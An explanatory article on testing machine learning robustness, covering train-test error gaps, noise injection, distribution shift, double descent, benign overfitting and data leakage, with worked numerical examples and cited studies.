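# Testing whether a trained model is robust: train-test error consistency and stability under added noise

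## What does it mean to say that a trained model is robust?

A trained model is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those under which its developers built it. Conditions can differ in many ways, and people often use two simple checks instead of testing them all. One compares the model's error on the data used to fit it with its error on data the developers set aside. The other adds random noise to the model's inputs and measures how much its performance changes.

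A trained model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). A classifier returns a category, such as "spam" or "not spam", and a regressor returns a number, such as the price of a house. A loss scores how wrong f(x) is when the true answer is y. For a classifier, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss is the fraction of predictions that are wrong. For a regressor, the loss is often the squared difference between f(x) and y, and its average is the mean squared error.

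The training set is the examples used to fit the model, and the training error is the model's average loss on them. The held-out set is examples that played no part in fitting or in choosing between candidate models, and the held-out error is the average loss on those. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the usual practice of splitting the data at random into training data for fitting, validation data for tuning the settings of the fitting algorithm, and test data for a final estimate of the error. The train-test gap is the held-out error minus the training error. In course slides from the University of Washington, a cubic curve fitted to 32 points has a mean squared error of 174 on those points and 192 on 30 new ones. The gap is 18, about a tenth of the training error, and the slides describe the curve as a predictor that generalizes.

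The comparison assumes that the examples in both sets are independent draws from one distribution (usually abbreviated to i.i.d.), meaning one fixed source of pairs (x, y). If this holds, the held-out error estimates the error on further examples from that source, but not from any other. A statistical test of whether the data the model is used on come from the same source would need vast data sets and a lot of computing, so, as Freiesleben and Grote note, people mostly justify the assumption by what they know of the field.

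### A definition in two parts

Wikipedia's article on robustness in computer science defines a machine learning algorithm as robust if either its testing error is consistent with its training error, or its performance is stable after some noise is added to the dataset. The only source cited for this definition is weak, an answer on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. The standard textbooks would not have helped much, since Freiesleben and Grote found no entry for "robustness" in the indexes of three influential ones published between 2009 and 2016.

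Statisticians had a more careful definition decades earlier. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, called a procedure robust if its answers are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, quote this sentence and believe that Box was the first to discuss the robustness of models. His definition applies to the procedure that turns data into answers, not to a single fitted model. It also requires the departures to be of a kind that occurs in practice, which the Wikipedia version does not.

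Box explained why that condition matters by an analogy with measurement error. Let β₀ be the value that some quantity has under the standard assumptions and β its real value. The error passed on to the result is then approximately

(β − β₀) × γ,

where γ is the rate at which the result changes as β changes. A large departure does little harm if γ is small, and a small one can do great harm if γ is large. Bartlett's test, a standard way of comparing variances, is extremely sensitive to how heavy the tails of the data are. The usual tests for comparing means are not. A statistician can work out γ from the mathematics of the procedure, but the sizes of the departures are a fact about the world, and no derivation supplies them. Noise injection, the addition of random perturbations to the inputs of a finished model, is in effect a way of measuring γ. Somebody still has to find out what noise the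 model will meet.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that a claim of robustness needs four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain (the range of changes considered) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). For the train-test comparison, the target is the average loss, the modifier is the sample of examples, the domain is other samples from the same distribution, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable gap. For noise injection, the target is the held-out error or the individual prediction, the modifier is the noise, the domain is its type and standard deviation σ, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable change. The words "consistent", "stable" and "some noise" in the Wikipedia definition specify almost none of this, so two people can apply it correctly to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

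Practice in a single applied field is just as varied. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, went through 274 records and found eight concepts of robustness:

- input perturbation, usually an accidental change that arises when the data are acquired or processed
- inputs that are partly missing
- wrong or uncertain labels in the training data
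- imbalanced data, in which one class is much rarer than the others
- the choice of features and how reliably they can be measured
- the choice of model, its settings and the way it is trained
- data from other populations, tasks or care settings
- deliberate attacks on the inputs

They counted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and concept. Input perturbation was the most common concept, at 142 of the 526 (27%), and imbalanced data was the least common, at 15. Their category of input perturbation includes rotated images, brightness changes, compression and outliers as well as random noise. Agreement between training error and test error is not among the eight concepts. So the noise half of the Wikipedia definition roughly matches the most common usage in that literature, while these researchers evidently use a different name for the other half.

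### Four questions under one word

People who ask whether a model is robust may have any of four questions in mind, and only one of them has a different name, generalization. A classifier that labels photographs of moles as benign or malignant can serve as an example.

One question is whether the model does as well on new data of the same kind as it did on its training data, for example on photographs of other patients taken at the same clinic with the same camera. Held-out error is the right measure of this. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) treat success on such data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, which amounts to rejecting the "either ... or" in the Wikipedia definition. Some theorists do use "robust" in nearly this sense. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) apply it to learning algorithms whose loss on a new example is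 close to the loss on a training example in the same region.

Random noise, such as grain added to photographs, does not depend on the model. It can do damage in two senses, by changing predictions or by raising the error. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, measure the probability that a perturbation changes a prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. Their example is an insurer that has turned down a customer and wants to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. The share of predictions that change is called the flip rate, and it can change even when the error does not. If, out of 100 predictions, noise turns 5 correct answers into mistakes and 5 mistakes into correct answers, the error is unchanged but the flip rate is 10%.

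In the worst-case sense, a model is robust if no small change to its input can make it fail. *UnbiasedNets* (2023) gives a typical formal definition, in which a network N is robust at an input x, within a bound Δx, if N(x + η) = N(x) for every perturbation η that alters no entry of x by more than Δx. The definition applies only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly. A single η that changes the output violates the condition, even if it is one among billions, and a test with random noise may never produce it. An adversarial perturbation is an η of this kind that someone has deliberately searched for. Conversely, Scher and Trügler show that the distance to the nearest input with a different label is not a valid measure of how well a prediction withstands accidental changes.

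Robustness can mean that a model works on data from elsewhere, such as photographs from another hospital, or from the same hospital five years later. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, repeats the well-known example of an image model that learned that grass predicts "cow" and fails outside the training distribution. Testing on held-out photographs from the original source could miss this failure because they would contain the same grass, and adding a little noise to the pixels would not remove it.

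Not everyone divides the vocabulary the same way. Scher and Trügler cite a 2021 draft taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, in which "robustness" means performance in other settings and "reliability" covers sensitivity to small changes in the input.

### Three ways for data to differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the distribution of the data the model is used on. Prakash and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

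Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a model trained on pictures of traffic signs from an area where it rarely snows. The model then has to read signs in heavy snow, which changes how they look but not what they mean.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how frequent the outcomes are. For example, a model that diagnoses flu from symptoms might be fitted to summer patients and then used in January, when far more patients have flu but its symptoms are the same.

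Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A model that predicts house prices from floor area and location will predict prices that are too low after ten years of rising prices, even if the houses themselves haven't changed.

The boundaries between these kinds of shift are not sharp. In the flu case, a cough is more likely to mean flu in January than in July, so the relation between input and outcome has changed too. Freiesleben and Grote give as an example of label shift a COVID-19 model built on the symptoms of 2020 and used in late 2022, when dry cough and loss of smell had become less typical of the disease. But it was mainly the symptoms of the disease that changed, which is closer to concept shift. The distinction still matters in practice, because a developer who knows that only the frequency of flu has changed can correct for the new frequency, whereas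 a changed relation between input and outcome calls for new labelled data.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these shifts a hard problem and think nobody should expect one model to be robust to all of them. Researchers also disagree about what to measure once the data have shifted. Most evaluations use accuracy. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho and Buhmann (2025) argue that this practice lacks a theoretical justification under covariate shift, and they propose a different measure.

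### Where the noise goes

"Adding some noise to the dataset" could describe three different operations, but only one, noise injection, tests a finished model. The tester adds noise to the trained model's inputs and measures its performance again without changing the model.

Developers also add noise to the training inputs before or during fitting. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, report that many studies found that small amounts of this jitter help generalization. Training with jitter builds in the assumption that slightly different inputs should give about the same output. It can make a model more robust, but the model still needs testing.

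Robustness to wrong labels in the training data is a property of the learning algorithm. An algorithm is robust in this sense if the models it builds from noisy data resemble those it builds from clean data. Labels may be wrong because experts disagree or, in one case that Balendran and colleagues list, because recorded treatment decisions are used in place of diagnoses. Scher and Trügler rightly regard this kind of robustness as fundamentally different from their own subject, since an algorithm that handles wrong labels badly can still produce a stable model from clean ones. *Robustness in train and test time* (Vepakomma, 2021) makes the same distinction, separating corrupted training data from distribution shift and adversarial perturbation.

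### The model that always gives the same answer

A classifier can pass both the train-test check and the noise check perfectly and be no more accurate than random guessing. For example, if 1,000 training examples and 1,000 held-out examples are each split evenly between two classes, a classifier that always returns "yes" is wrong on 500 examples in each set. Both error rates are 50%, so the train-test gap is zero. Noise of any size leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so the flip rate is also zero. Similarly, a regressor that always returns the average of its training outcomes never changes its predictions, and its error on fresh data from the same source will be close to its training error.

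More elaborate definitions have the same problem if they measure only change. One score that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe divides accuracy on perturbed data by accuracy on clean data, with 1 as the ideal. The constant classifier is 50% accurate on both, so it scores 1. It also meets the worst-case condition in *UnbiasedNets* at every input it classifies correctly. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness trivial when the modifier has no effect on the target. Prakash and colleagues warn that a good model should react to large changes in important variables, and that a model that does not is flat and may be underfit, meaning too simple to have captured the pattern in the data.

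Statisticians put performance first, which kept a stable but useless method from counting as robust. Cook's *Robust statistics* lists Peter Huber's three requirements for a robust method. The first is good efficiency when the method's assumptions hold, and the other two concern deviations from those assumptions. *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness* (Sáez, Luengo and Herrera, 2016) treats performance and robustness as independent concepts and introduces a measure that accounts for both. The simplest fix is to require a minimum level of performance. Ben Braiek and Khomh define a robust model as one whose performance stays above a permitted level under a stated range of changes. On balanced data, any minimum above 50% rules out a classifier that always gives the same answer.

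The minimum accuracy required has to be higher on unbalanced data. One of the studies that Balendran and colleagues reviewed used COVID-19 data in which 11% of patients died. On such data, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 89% of the time, so it would meet a required accuracy of 85%. It also shows no gap between training and test accuracy, and its predictions never change under added noise, yet it misses every death. The required accuracy must exceed that of the best constant prediction, or else apply to each class separately.

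## What does the gap between training error and held-out error tell you?

The wider the gap between training error and held-out error, the less reliable training error is as a guide to how the model will do on further data from the same source. A model with a narrow gap may still be bad, because both errors can be high.

Theoretical work, such as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), defines the gap as the absolute difference between a classifier's training error and its true probability of making a mistake on a new example. We can't compute that probability because the distribution behind the data is unknown, so we use the held-out error to estimate it. In practice, it is better to keep the sign of the difference, because a held-out error below the training error has different causes from one above it.

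For a regressor, the size of the gap depends on the unit of the outcome. If a model predicts house prices, switching from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies the gap in mean squared error by a million. The gap can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the training error or the variance of the noise in the outcomes.

### Why training error is too low

A fitting algorithm picks a model for doing well on the training examples, and part of doing well is luck. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each guess 100 yes-or-no labels by tossing a coin. The best of them will get about 66 labels right, so its training error will be about 34%, but its error on new examples will still be 50%.

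For regression there is an exact formula. Let y_i be the outcome of training example i, f(x_i) the fitted model's prediction for it, and n the number of examples. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the expected gap, when the new outcomes come from the same inputs as the training outcomes, as

(2/n) × the sum over i of Cov(y_i, f(x_i)).

Each covariance measures how strongly an outcome pulls the model's prediction towards itself. If the developer chose the model without looking at the data, every covariance is zero and so is the expected gap. If the model reproduces every training outcome exactly, each covariance equals σ², the variance of the noise in the outcomes (not of noise added to the inputs), and the expected gap is 2σ². Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*,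 attribute the result to the statistician Bradley Efron and point out that it needs no assumptions about the fitted model.

### How precisely a held-out set measures error

Held-out examples played no part in choosing the model, so the held-out error is right on average. It still varies from one held-out set to another. For a classifier with error rate e and m held-out examples, the 95% interval is approximately

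e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/m).

At an error of 5%, this is ±1.9 percentage points with 500 examples and ±0.4 points with 10,000. A classifier with a training error of 4% and a held-out error of 5% on 500 examples therefore has a gap between −0.9 and 2.9 points. The data are compatible with no gap or with one nearly three times the measured gap of 1 point.

Sampling error is often a bigger problem in regression, because a few large errors dominate the average. The cubic curve in the University of Washington slides had a mean squared error of 192 on 30 new points. If its errors are roughly normal, the standard error of that estimate is 192 × √(2/30), or about 50. The gap of 18 between training and held-out error is well within this sampling error, so the example is weak evidence that the curve generalizes.

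Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds for any error rate and any sample size. For one classifier, chosen before anyone looks at the m examples, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by t or more is at most

2 × exp(−2mt²).

At 95% confidence, the inequality gives limits of ±6.1 percentage points with 500 examples and ±1.4 with 10,000. These are wider than the approximate limits because the inequality must hold even when the error rate is 50%, where sampling variation is greatest.

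The same inequality does not apply to the training set, even though that set is usually much larger, because the classifier was not chosen before seeing that data. In the coin-tossing example, the inequality limits the chance that a given classifier's error on 100 examples will be 16 points below its true error to 1.2%. But there were 1,000 classifiers to choose from, and adding up their 1.2% chances gives a bound of 12, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

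Statistical learning theory deals with this by bounding the deviation for every model in a class at once, a property called uniform convergence. If there are M models, n training examples and a permitted failure probability δ, the margin becomes

t = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, t is 23 points. A training error of 34% is then compatible with a true error of up to 57%, a range that includes the actual 50%. For infinite classes, a measure of flexibility called capacity replaces M, and Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that uniform convergence holds if and only if the capacity is finite. They also stress that uniform convergence concerns only the difference between the two errors. If even the best model in a class is bad, uniform convergence only ensures that the training error will be high too.

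### A correct model has a gap too

A gap does not mean that something has gone wrong. Suppose that an outcome really is a linear function of 20 inputs plus noise of variance 1, and that an analyst fits exactly this model by least squares to 200 examples. The noise in the 200 outcomes can point in 200 independent directions. With p = 20 coefficients, the fit absorbs the noise in 20 of them and leaves 180, so the expected training error is

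σ²(1 − p/n) = 1 − 20/200 = 0.9.

The noise that the fit absorbed does not disappear. It is now in the predictions, where it adds an average variance of 20/200 = 0.1. Fresh outcomes at the same inputs bring their own noise, so the expected error on them is

σ²(1 + p/n) = 1 + 20/200 = 1.1.

The gap is 0.2, which matches the 2σ²p/n that Rosset and Tibshirani derive for least squares. The training error is below the noise variance of 1, which is the lowest expected error any model can have on new outcomes.

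Held-out examples normally have new inputs as well as new outcomes. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares the expected error on new inputs is never lower than on the old ones. If the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, it is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), about 1.11 in this case. The difference is small here, but it grows quickly if the analyst adds useless inputs, whose true coefficients are zero:

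| Coefficients (p) | Training error | Error at the same inputs | Error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 10.5 |
| 198 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 199 |

All four models contain the true relation. As the number of coefficients approaches the number of examples, the training error goes to zero and the error on new inputs becomes very large.

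### Reading the two errors together

Training error and held-out error can only be judged high or low against a reference. The error of the best constant prediction gives an upper reference point, and the noise in the outcomes gives a lower one, though we can usually only guess how large that noise is.

When both the training and held-out errors are low, the model works on data from this source, as long as leakage hasn't made the held-out error misleadingly low.

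A low training error with a high held-out error is the usual sign of overfitting, in which the model has fitted chance patterns in the training sample. More training data, fewer inputs or a penalty on large coefficients may help. The same gap appears if the held-out data come from a different source, so it is worth checking how the data were split.

A model can have a small gap and still be useless, because both errors may be high. When they are, either the model is too simple to capture the pattern, or the inputs don't contain enough information to predict the outcome. Fitting a more flexible model can help tell these apart. If its training and held-out errors are both lower than the first model's, the first model was too simple. More examples of the same kind will do little to improve the original model, because its two errors are already close.

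Sometimes the held-out error is lower than the training error. With a small held-out set, this may be luck. In neural networks, it often happens because the two errors are measured under different conditions. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and augmentation crops or distorts the training images, but both are usually turned off for testing. A network might misclassify 8% of the distorted training images, 3% of the originals and 5% of the held-out images. The training log would show a gap of −3 points, but the gap under equal conditions is +2. Some training logs also average the error over a whole pass through the data, including the early part when the model was worse.

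The remedy is to measure the error on the training examples again after training, with dropout and augmentation switched off. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of how the gap grows during fine-tuning, does this on a fixed subset of the training data.

### Gaps in parts of the data

An average over all examples can hide a large gap in a small group. Suppose a classifier has a training error of 2% in both a common group and a rare one. Its held-out error is 3% on 9,500 examples from the common group and 22% on 500 examples from the rare group. The overall held-out error is just under 4%, so the overall gap is about 2 points, even though the gap in the rare group is 20 points.

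Prakash and colleagues recommend dividing the training and test data into the same segments and comparing the gap between training and test error across them. The segments may be based on the values of an input or on regions such as the tails of a distribution and areas where data are sparse. This shows where the model overfits, and so where more data or a simpler model would help. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) plot the errors of two large image classifiers by region of the input space and find that the errors cluster in particular regions.

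Small groups have large sampling errors, however. In the example, the 22% error has an interval of about ±3.6 points, so the problem is real. But suppose an analyst splits 2,000 held-out examples into 40 groups of 50. Even if the true error is 5% in every group, one or two groups will probably show an error of 12% or more by chance. A group that stands out in such a search needs checking on new examples.

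### A larger gap can go with a better model

The least-squares example also shows why the gap is a bad way to choose between models. Suppose the 20 inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and each contributes 0.05 to the variance of the outcome. One analyst uses all 20 inputs and another uses only five. In the five-input model, the 15 missing inputs act as extra noise of variance 0.75, which brings the total noise variance to 1.75.

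| Inputs used | Training error | Error at new inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 |

The model with 20 inputs has more than twice the gap between training and held-out error, but its error on new data is 38% lower because its training error fell by more than its gap rose. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would therefore mean choosing the one with the higher error on new data.

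The held-out error is the training error plus the gap, and only this sum matters for prediction. The gap alone can rank models only if their training errors are equal. Interpolating models meet this condition because they fit their training data with essentially zero error, but their gap is then essentially equal to their held-out error.

### Networks that fit random labels

Textbooks once warned against interpolating models, but large neural networks made them common. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much such networks can fit. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained a small version of the image network Inception on the true labels, then trained the same network with the same settings after replacing every training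 label with a random one.

The network reached 100% training accuracy with both the true labels and random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with random labels, about what guessing would give. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 points to 90, although the architecture, the number of parameters and the optimizer were the same. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the training error stayed at zero while the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

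The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A network trained on it with random labels reached 95.2% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy.

Standard methods for preventing overfitting did not explain the difference. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, Inception reached a test accuracy of 89.05% with random cropping and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% without either. Among the networks that fitted the true labels perfectly, test error ranged from 10.7% for the best Inception network to 49.5% for a plain network with one hidden layer, so a training error of zero gave almost no information about the test error.

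The experiment is a problem for uniform convergence. The Inception network has 1,649,402 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of about 53 million possible networks, and the formula for finite classes gives a margin t of about 19 with 50,000 examples. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a margin of 19 rules out nothing. More refined measures of capacity have the same problem, as Zhang and colleagues argue, because a class that can fit random labels has about the highest capacity possible.

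Random labels are also a useful test for newer bounds. Than and Phan set an upper limit on a model's error by adding a margin to its training error. The margin depends on how many training examples fall into each region of the data, not on the network. For a large ImageNet network with a held-out error of 20%, the limit is 30%, so the margin is at most 30 points. Their theorem covers any model fitted to independent examples with a bounded loss, so with the same regions, a network fitted to random labels with a training error of 4.8% would get a limit of at most 35%. The real error of such a network is 99.9%. The theorem therefore cannot hold as generally as stated, and a held-out set remains the safer way to find the error.

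### Double descent

The table of least-squares errors stopped at 198 coefficients for 200 examples. With more coefficients than examples, infinitely many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the error on new data depends on which one the algorithm picks. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* by fitting models with more and more random features to 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. When several solutions fitted equally well, they took the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

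As the number of features grew, the test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every training image and classified test images no better than guessing. With more features, the test error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. The researchers called this pattern double descent. The smallest models had similar training and test errors, but they predicted worse than the largest models, which had zero training error.

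Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by smoothness. At the peak, the model has just enough features to pass through all the points, so it must bend sharply. With more features, it can fit the same points more smoothly. In their one-dimensional example with 10 data points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled norm of the coefficients from about 695 to 159.

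In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern networks. In one experiment, they trained ResNet18, a standard image network, at many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, after making 15% of the labels wrong. The test error peaked at the width where the training error approached zero. They propose that the peak comes when the number of training examples is close to the largest number the training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so a large network's test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reproduces this effect with ResNet18 and up to 20% wrong labels.

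More training data can even raise the test loss near the peak. For some sizes of translation model, Nakkiran and colleagues got a higher test loss with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak to those sizes.

Double descent does not occur in every setting. Nakkiran and colleagues saw it most strongly with wrong labels, and on CIFAR-10 with clean labels they found a plateau instead of a peak. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back at least three decades and shows it in linear models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because developers stop training early. A developer is therefore more likely to see the ordinary U-shaped curve than a second descent.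 However, a widening gap alone does not show which side of a peak a model is on.

### Benign overfitting

It is more surprising for a model that interpolates its training data to predict well when the training outcomes are noisy, because the model has fitted all the noise too. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when fitting the noise does no harm, for the linear model with the smallest norm among those that fit the data perfectly.

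The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose that they vary a lot in a few directions and very little in a great many others. The few important directions carry the pattern. The fit can spread the noise thinly over the unimportant ones, where it hardly affects predictions because new inputs barely vary in those directions. Let k be the number of important directions and R the effective number of unimportant ones, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. Up to a constant factor, the noise then adds

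σ² × (k/n + n/R)

to the error on new data. With 10 important directions, 1,000 examples and 100,000 unimportant directions of equal variance, this is σ² × (0.01 + 0.01), or 2% of the noise variance. With only a few thousand unimportant directions, the second term would be large and the overfitting would not be benign. The total variance must also be small enough, relative to the number of examples, for the fit to recover the pattern.

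In the benign case, the training error is 0 and the held-out error is close to σ², so the gap is also close to σ². If σ² is 1, this gap is about five times that of the correct model with 20 coefficients fitted to 200 examples, yet both models predict nearly as well as possible.

Comparing errors at the training inputs would be even more misleading. Patil and colleagues show that every interpolating model has an expected error of 2σ² on fresh outcomes at those inputs, because it reproduces the noise in the training outcomes. This error is the same whether the model is smooth or swings wildly between the training points, so only new inputs can distinguish the two.

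It is still unclear how far these results explain neural networks. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that even in linear regression, benign overfitting can depend on whether the data are normally distributed and on which norm the algorithm minimizes. A small norm also does not reliably indicate a good model. In one MNIST experiment by Zhang and colleagues, preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many proposed explanations call the preferred solution "simple" without a theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to low error on new data. As the random labels show, i.i.d. sampling and a perfect fit are not enough to predict low error on new data, so an explanation must also take into account properties of the data.

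### The gap in large language models

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, most models train on each text about once. The training loss on a text is measured before the model has trained on it, so it is in effect a held-out loss, and the gap is close to zero whether the model is good or bad. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) adds that developers usually judge these models on benchmark tasks that differ from next-token prediction, which makes the ordinary comparison of training and test error invalid.

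The gap becomes informative again when developers repeat the data. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) describes language models trained repeatedly on fixed subsets of a web corpus. The training loss kept falling, but the held-out loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Larger models reached the minimum sooner. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for diffusion language models and finds that more unique data delays the rise. Developers can use the two curves to decide when to stop training, but the signal to stop is the rise in held-out loss, because the gap was already widening while the model was still improving.

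The gap also matters for privacy. *TRAP* (2026) measures memorization by comparing the probability a model assigns to a training text with the probability a reference model assigns to it. If the two models were trained in the same way, the expected value of this measure over the training texts equals the test loss minus the training loss. A model with a wider gap has therefore memorized more of its training data on average, even if its held-out loss is low.

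*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* offers an explanation of how the gap grows during fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Early in training, the model reduces its loss by learning features that many examples share, which also helps on held-out examples. Later, most of the remaining loss depends on features found in only a few examples, so the same reduction in training loss brings a smaller reduction in held-out loss. Measures based on this idea, which use only training data, tracked the gap in all 90 language runs in the study. They can show that overfitting is under way, but this result does not establish that they can predict the held-out error.

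Held-out loss is a better guide to quality than the gap, though not a perfect one. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight small models on five benchmarks. The seven models trained with augmentation all had lower held-out loss than the baseline and higher average accuracy than its 41.0%. However, the order of the models by loss did not match their order by accuracy.

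Trying to make the gap small can also favour the wrong training data. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the ordinary gap, measured on held-out examples similar to the training data, from the further loss of performance on test examples that differ from the training data. As the training examples became harder, the ordinary gap grew and the further loss shrank. With more training data, the ordinary gap narrowed and the best choice of training examples shifted towards harder ones.

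## When is the held-out error itself misleading?

Held-out error is a fair estimate of a model's error on new examples from the same source only if the held-out examples did not influence the model and are labeled correctly. Otherwise, training and held-out error can both be low and close together while the model does badly on new examples.

The best-known cause of a misleading held-out error is leakage, where a model is fitted or selected using information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types, from having no test set to testing on an unrepresentative sample.

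### Preprocessing before the split

Suppose a researcher has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements of each that are no better than coin tosses. The researcher looks for the measurement that best matches the diagnoses of all 100 patients and finds one that matches for about 69 of them. After this search, the researcher splits the patients at random into 50 for training and 50 for testing. A model that uses the chosen measurement will have an error of about 31% in both halves, so the train-test gap is close to zero, but its error on new patients will be 50%.

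Other steps can leak information in the same way. Imputation fills in missing values with guesses based on the rest of the data, and if that data includes the test set, the guesses carry information from the test set into training. Oversampling copies examples of a rare class to balance the data. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that if this happens before the split, copies of the same example can end up in both the training and test sets.

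One way to detect such a leak is to shuffle the outcomes at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the preprocessing. Shuffling leaves nothing to learn, so the held-out error should rise to the level of guessing. In the example, it would stay at about 31%, which reveals the leak. The remedy is to split the data first and base every later step on the training data alone. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, the preprocessing must be repeated for every turn.

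### The same patient on both sides

Medical datasets often contain several images of each patient. If there are ten per patient and a developer randomly assigns 80% of all images to training, the chance that a test image comes from a patient with no images in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model can then do well on the test by recognizing patients instead of the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but tested its model on patients who were also in the training set.

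Exact copies of test examples in the training set are easy to find. Near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, require a search for the training example most similar to each test example. If the error is much lower on test examples with a close match, the overall held-out error is probably too low. Another check is to split the data again so that no patient appears in both sets, and see whether the held-out error rises.

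The remedy is to split the data by patient, which *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) lists among the designs that resist leakage, along with testing on later data and on data from elsewhere. Splitting this way works only if the developer knows which examples are related. Proteins from the same family also resemble each other, for example, and in many datasets nobody knows all the ways the examples depend on each other.

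### Features recorded after the outcome

A model can also use an input that exists only because the outcome has already happened. One study that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs to treat it. This input would be just as informative in the held-out set as in the training set, so neither comparing the two errors nor splitting the data more carefully could expose the problem.

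Detecting this kind of leakage takes knowledge of the field. A single input that predicts the outcome almost perfectly is suspicious, and someone should check when each input's value becomes known. The remedy is to choose a moment of prediction and drop any input recorded after it, or replace that input with its earlier values.

A random split can also leak information about the future if a model is meant to forecast next year's events, because the model can train on later years and predict earlier ones. For such a model, all the test data should come from after the training data.

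### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that document leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. They call this a lower bound because most of those papers were based only on the text of the studies, not their code. By May 2024, their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected studies in 30 fields. One review on the list found pitfalls in 156 of 171 legal studies. The list is made up of papers written to find errors, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all research is affected.

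Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil war. Of 12 studies with complete code and data, four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage, and correcting it eliminated the advantage in three and almost eliminated it in the fourth.

The largest change was in a 2016 study by Muchlinski and colleagues, who used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 inputs. They imputed the training and test sets together, using the outcomes, so the filled-in values partly encoded whether a war had started. The appendix to an earlier version, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives the results before and after correction as AUC, the probability that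 the model scores a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Reported AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Muchlinski and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.64 |
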